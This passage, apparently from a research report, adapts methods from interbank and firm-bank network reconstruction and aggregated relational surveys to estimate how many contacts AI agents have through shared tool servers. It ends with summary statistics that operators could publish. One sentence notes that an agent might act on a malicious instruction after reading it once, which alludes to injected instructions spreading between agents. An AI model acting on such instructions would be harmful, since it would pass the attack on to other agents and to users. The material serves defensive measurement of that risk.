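- **How large the loans are.** Maximum entropy and a related method that draws loan sizes from a fitted statistical distribution did best.
- **Which banks' failures would do the most damage.** The same two methods came closest to the true ranking, with maximum entropy second.

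A good score like the first result doesn't mean that a method found the hubs. In the Italian interbank network, only 1.1% of possible links existed, so a method that drew no links would be right for 98.9% of pairs.

Maximum entropy estimated the number of partners poorly. In the German network of about 592 banks, the average bank lent to 19.6 others. The simple maximum-entropy formula predicts that every bank that lends will lend to every bank that borrows, which could give each lender nearly 600 partners. Squartini and colleagues show that the share of its predicted links that are real equals the network's density, which is no better than random guessing. In the German network, that share would be 3.3%.

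The ranking of dangerous banks survived these errors because, as Anand and colleagues suggest, their measure of contagion depends more on the size of loans than on the pattern of links. That may not hold for agents, since an agent might need to read a malicious instruction only once to act on it.

Among methods that generate many possible networks instead of one, one that makes links more likely between larger banks clearly performed best. The formula with z works on the same principle.

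Pirogova, Mancini and colleagues (2026), in *Topology as information*, used that formula on a closer parallel to agents and tool servers. They collected the links between Italian firms and the banks that lent to them from the firms' 2022 accounts, in one sample of 113 corporate groups and another of 175 firms. Like tool servers, a few large banks had many clients, while a typical firm borrowed from only a few banks. The researchers gave the formula the total lending of each bank, the total borrowing of each firm and the overall density of links. They then compared the expected degrees with the real ones:

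| | Correlation, corporate groups | Correlation, individual firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms each bank lent to | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Number of banks each firm borrowed from | −0.05 | 0.04 |

A few very large banks may account for much of the high correlation in the first row, since the rank correlations were lower, at 0.77 and 0.73. In the second row, the amount a firm borrowed gave almost no information about how many banks it used.

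If agents resemble these firms, call totals could identify the tool servers with the most users but not the agents with the most contacts. This is a reason for caution, but the samples cover only large Italian firms, so they don't show how well the formula would perform on agents.

Extra totals for groups can help constrain a reconstruction. *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (2026) adds the known flows between industries to a reconstruction of trade between firms. The equivalent for agents would be the number of calls from, say, coding agents to ticket trackers. In that study, maximum entropy did worse than simpler methods the researchers propose, so the estimate that assumes the least isn't always the most accurate.

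### Asking operators about kinds of agents

Operators may be willing to publish counts of their agents' contacts without naming the other agents. Sociologists collect similar data, called aggregated relational data, by asking people how many others they know with a certain trait. Researchers might ask operators, "How many billing agents did this agent exchange text with last month?"

If the researcher knows how common each kind of agent is, they can estimate an agent's degree from the answers. Suppose billing, translation and scheduling agents together make up 200 of 1,000 agents. An agent that had contact with 8 of them would have an estimated 8 / 0.2 = 40 contacts.

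If an agent's contacts are a representative mix of the population, each has a 20% chance of being one of the three kinds. The answers can then be treated as a random 20% sample of contacts, so the earlier corrections for the mean and second moment apply with p = 20%. Individual estimates are still rough, especially for agents with few contacts. The survey also has to include some hubs, which a small random sample can easily miss.

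This simple method needs three things to be true:

- **The researcher knows the size of each group.** If there are really 400 agents of these kinds instead of 200, the estimated degrees will be twice as high as they should be.
- **Operators can recognise the kinds.** An agent that doesn't disclose that it is an AI, or what it does, will be missing from the answers.
- **Contacts are a representative mix.** An accounting firm's agents probably deal with more billing agents than most do. If 40% of their contacts belong to the three kinds, the estimate will again be double the true degree.

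Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2017), in *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data*, relax the third assumption with a statistical model. Applied to agents, their procedure would be:

1. Ask five to eight questions of this kind about a random sample of agents, perhaps 30%.
2. Collect basic facts about every agent in the population, such as its industry and main task.
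3. Use the answers to fit a model in which each agent has its own tendency to form links and a position in an abstract space, where nearby agents are more likely to be in contact.
4. Give each agent outside the survey the estimated values of similar agents in it.
5. Generate many graphs from the model and calculate the degree distribution of each.

In the model, the probability of a link between agents i and j is proportional to

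exp(ν_i + ν_j − ζ·d_ij)

where ν is an agent's tendency to form links, d_ij is the distance between the two agents, and ζ sets how much distance matters. The billing agents that an accounting firm's agents deal with would sit close to them in this space, so the model wouldn't mistake a specialised agent for a hub.

Breza and colleagues tested the procedure on 75 Indian villages where the links among nearly 16,500 households were already known. They worked out how a 30% sample would have answered the survey questions and found that the model recovered many features of the networks reasonably well. They estimate that such a survey costs 70% to 80% less than collecting every link.

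A follow-up, *Consistently estimating graph statistics using Aggregated Relational Data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), explains which network features the method can estimate well. The method should work well for a node's degree but poorly for whether a particular link exists, and it is unlikely to work well for how often a node lies on the shortest path between others.

The result for degree is weaker than it looks for agents with few contacts. The proof concerns degree divided by population size. In a population of 1,000, mistaking 4 contacts for 8 changes that figure by only 0.004 but doubles the estimated degree. The researchers' main simulations also used much denser networks, with 250 nodes averaging about 20 links each, or 8% of all possible links, compared with 0.6% in the running example. The 2017 study warns that the answers may carry too little information when a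 network is very sparse, although the model's wide error ranges would make this visible.

The follow-up's simulations also leave out mistakes about who belongs to which group. Such mistakes could be a serious problem with agents, because an operator's logs may record an address or account name but not the kind of agent behind it. Operators could reduce these mistakes by asking about agents whose kind is easy to check, such as those that connect through a well-known company's official account.

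### Which summaries to publish

Providers, operators and registries could narrow the limits with a few figures, each for a stated unit and time window:

- **The second moment itself.** Anyone who can calculate the mean number of contacts can also average the squares. If the publisher adds noise for privacy, it should say how much.
- **The shares of contacts held by the top 1% and top 10%, with a ceiling on the largest degree.** The ceiling can be a round number. In the running example, stating that no agent has more than 250 contacts would by itself cut the upper limit on the second moment from 2,975 to 1,490.
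- **The number of distinct agent–server pairs, along with call totals for each server.** The number of pairs keeps a reconstruction from linking everything to everything. Distinct servers per agent would be better still, since call volume may be a poor guide to it.
- **The number of users that popular servers have in common.** An agent that uses two text-sharing servers, one with 500 users and one with 300, could have anywhere from 499 to 798 possible contacts through them. If the publisher adds that 120 agents use both, the number is exactly 679.
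- **Whether each server lets one user's agents read what another's have written.** Registries rarely know who uses a server, but they could ask its developer this question when the developer registers it.
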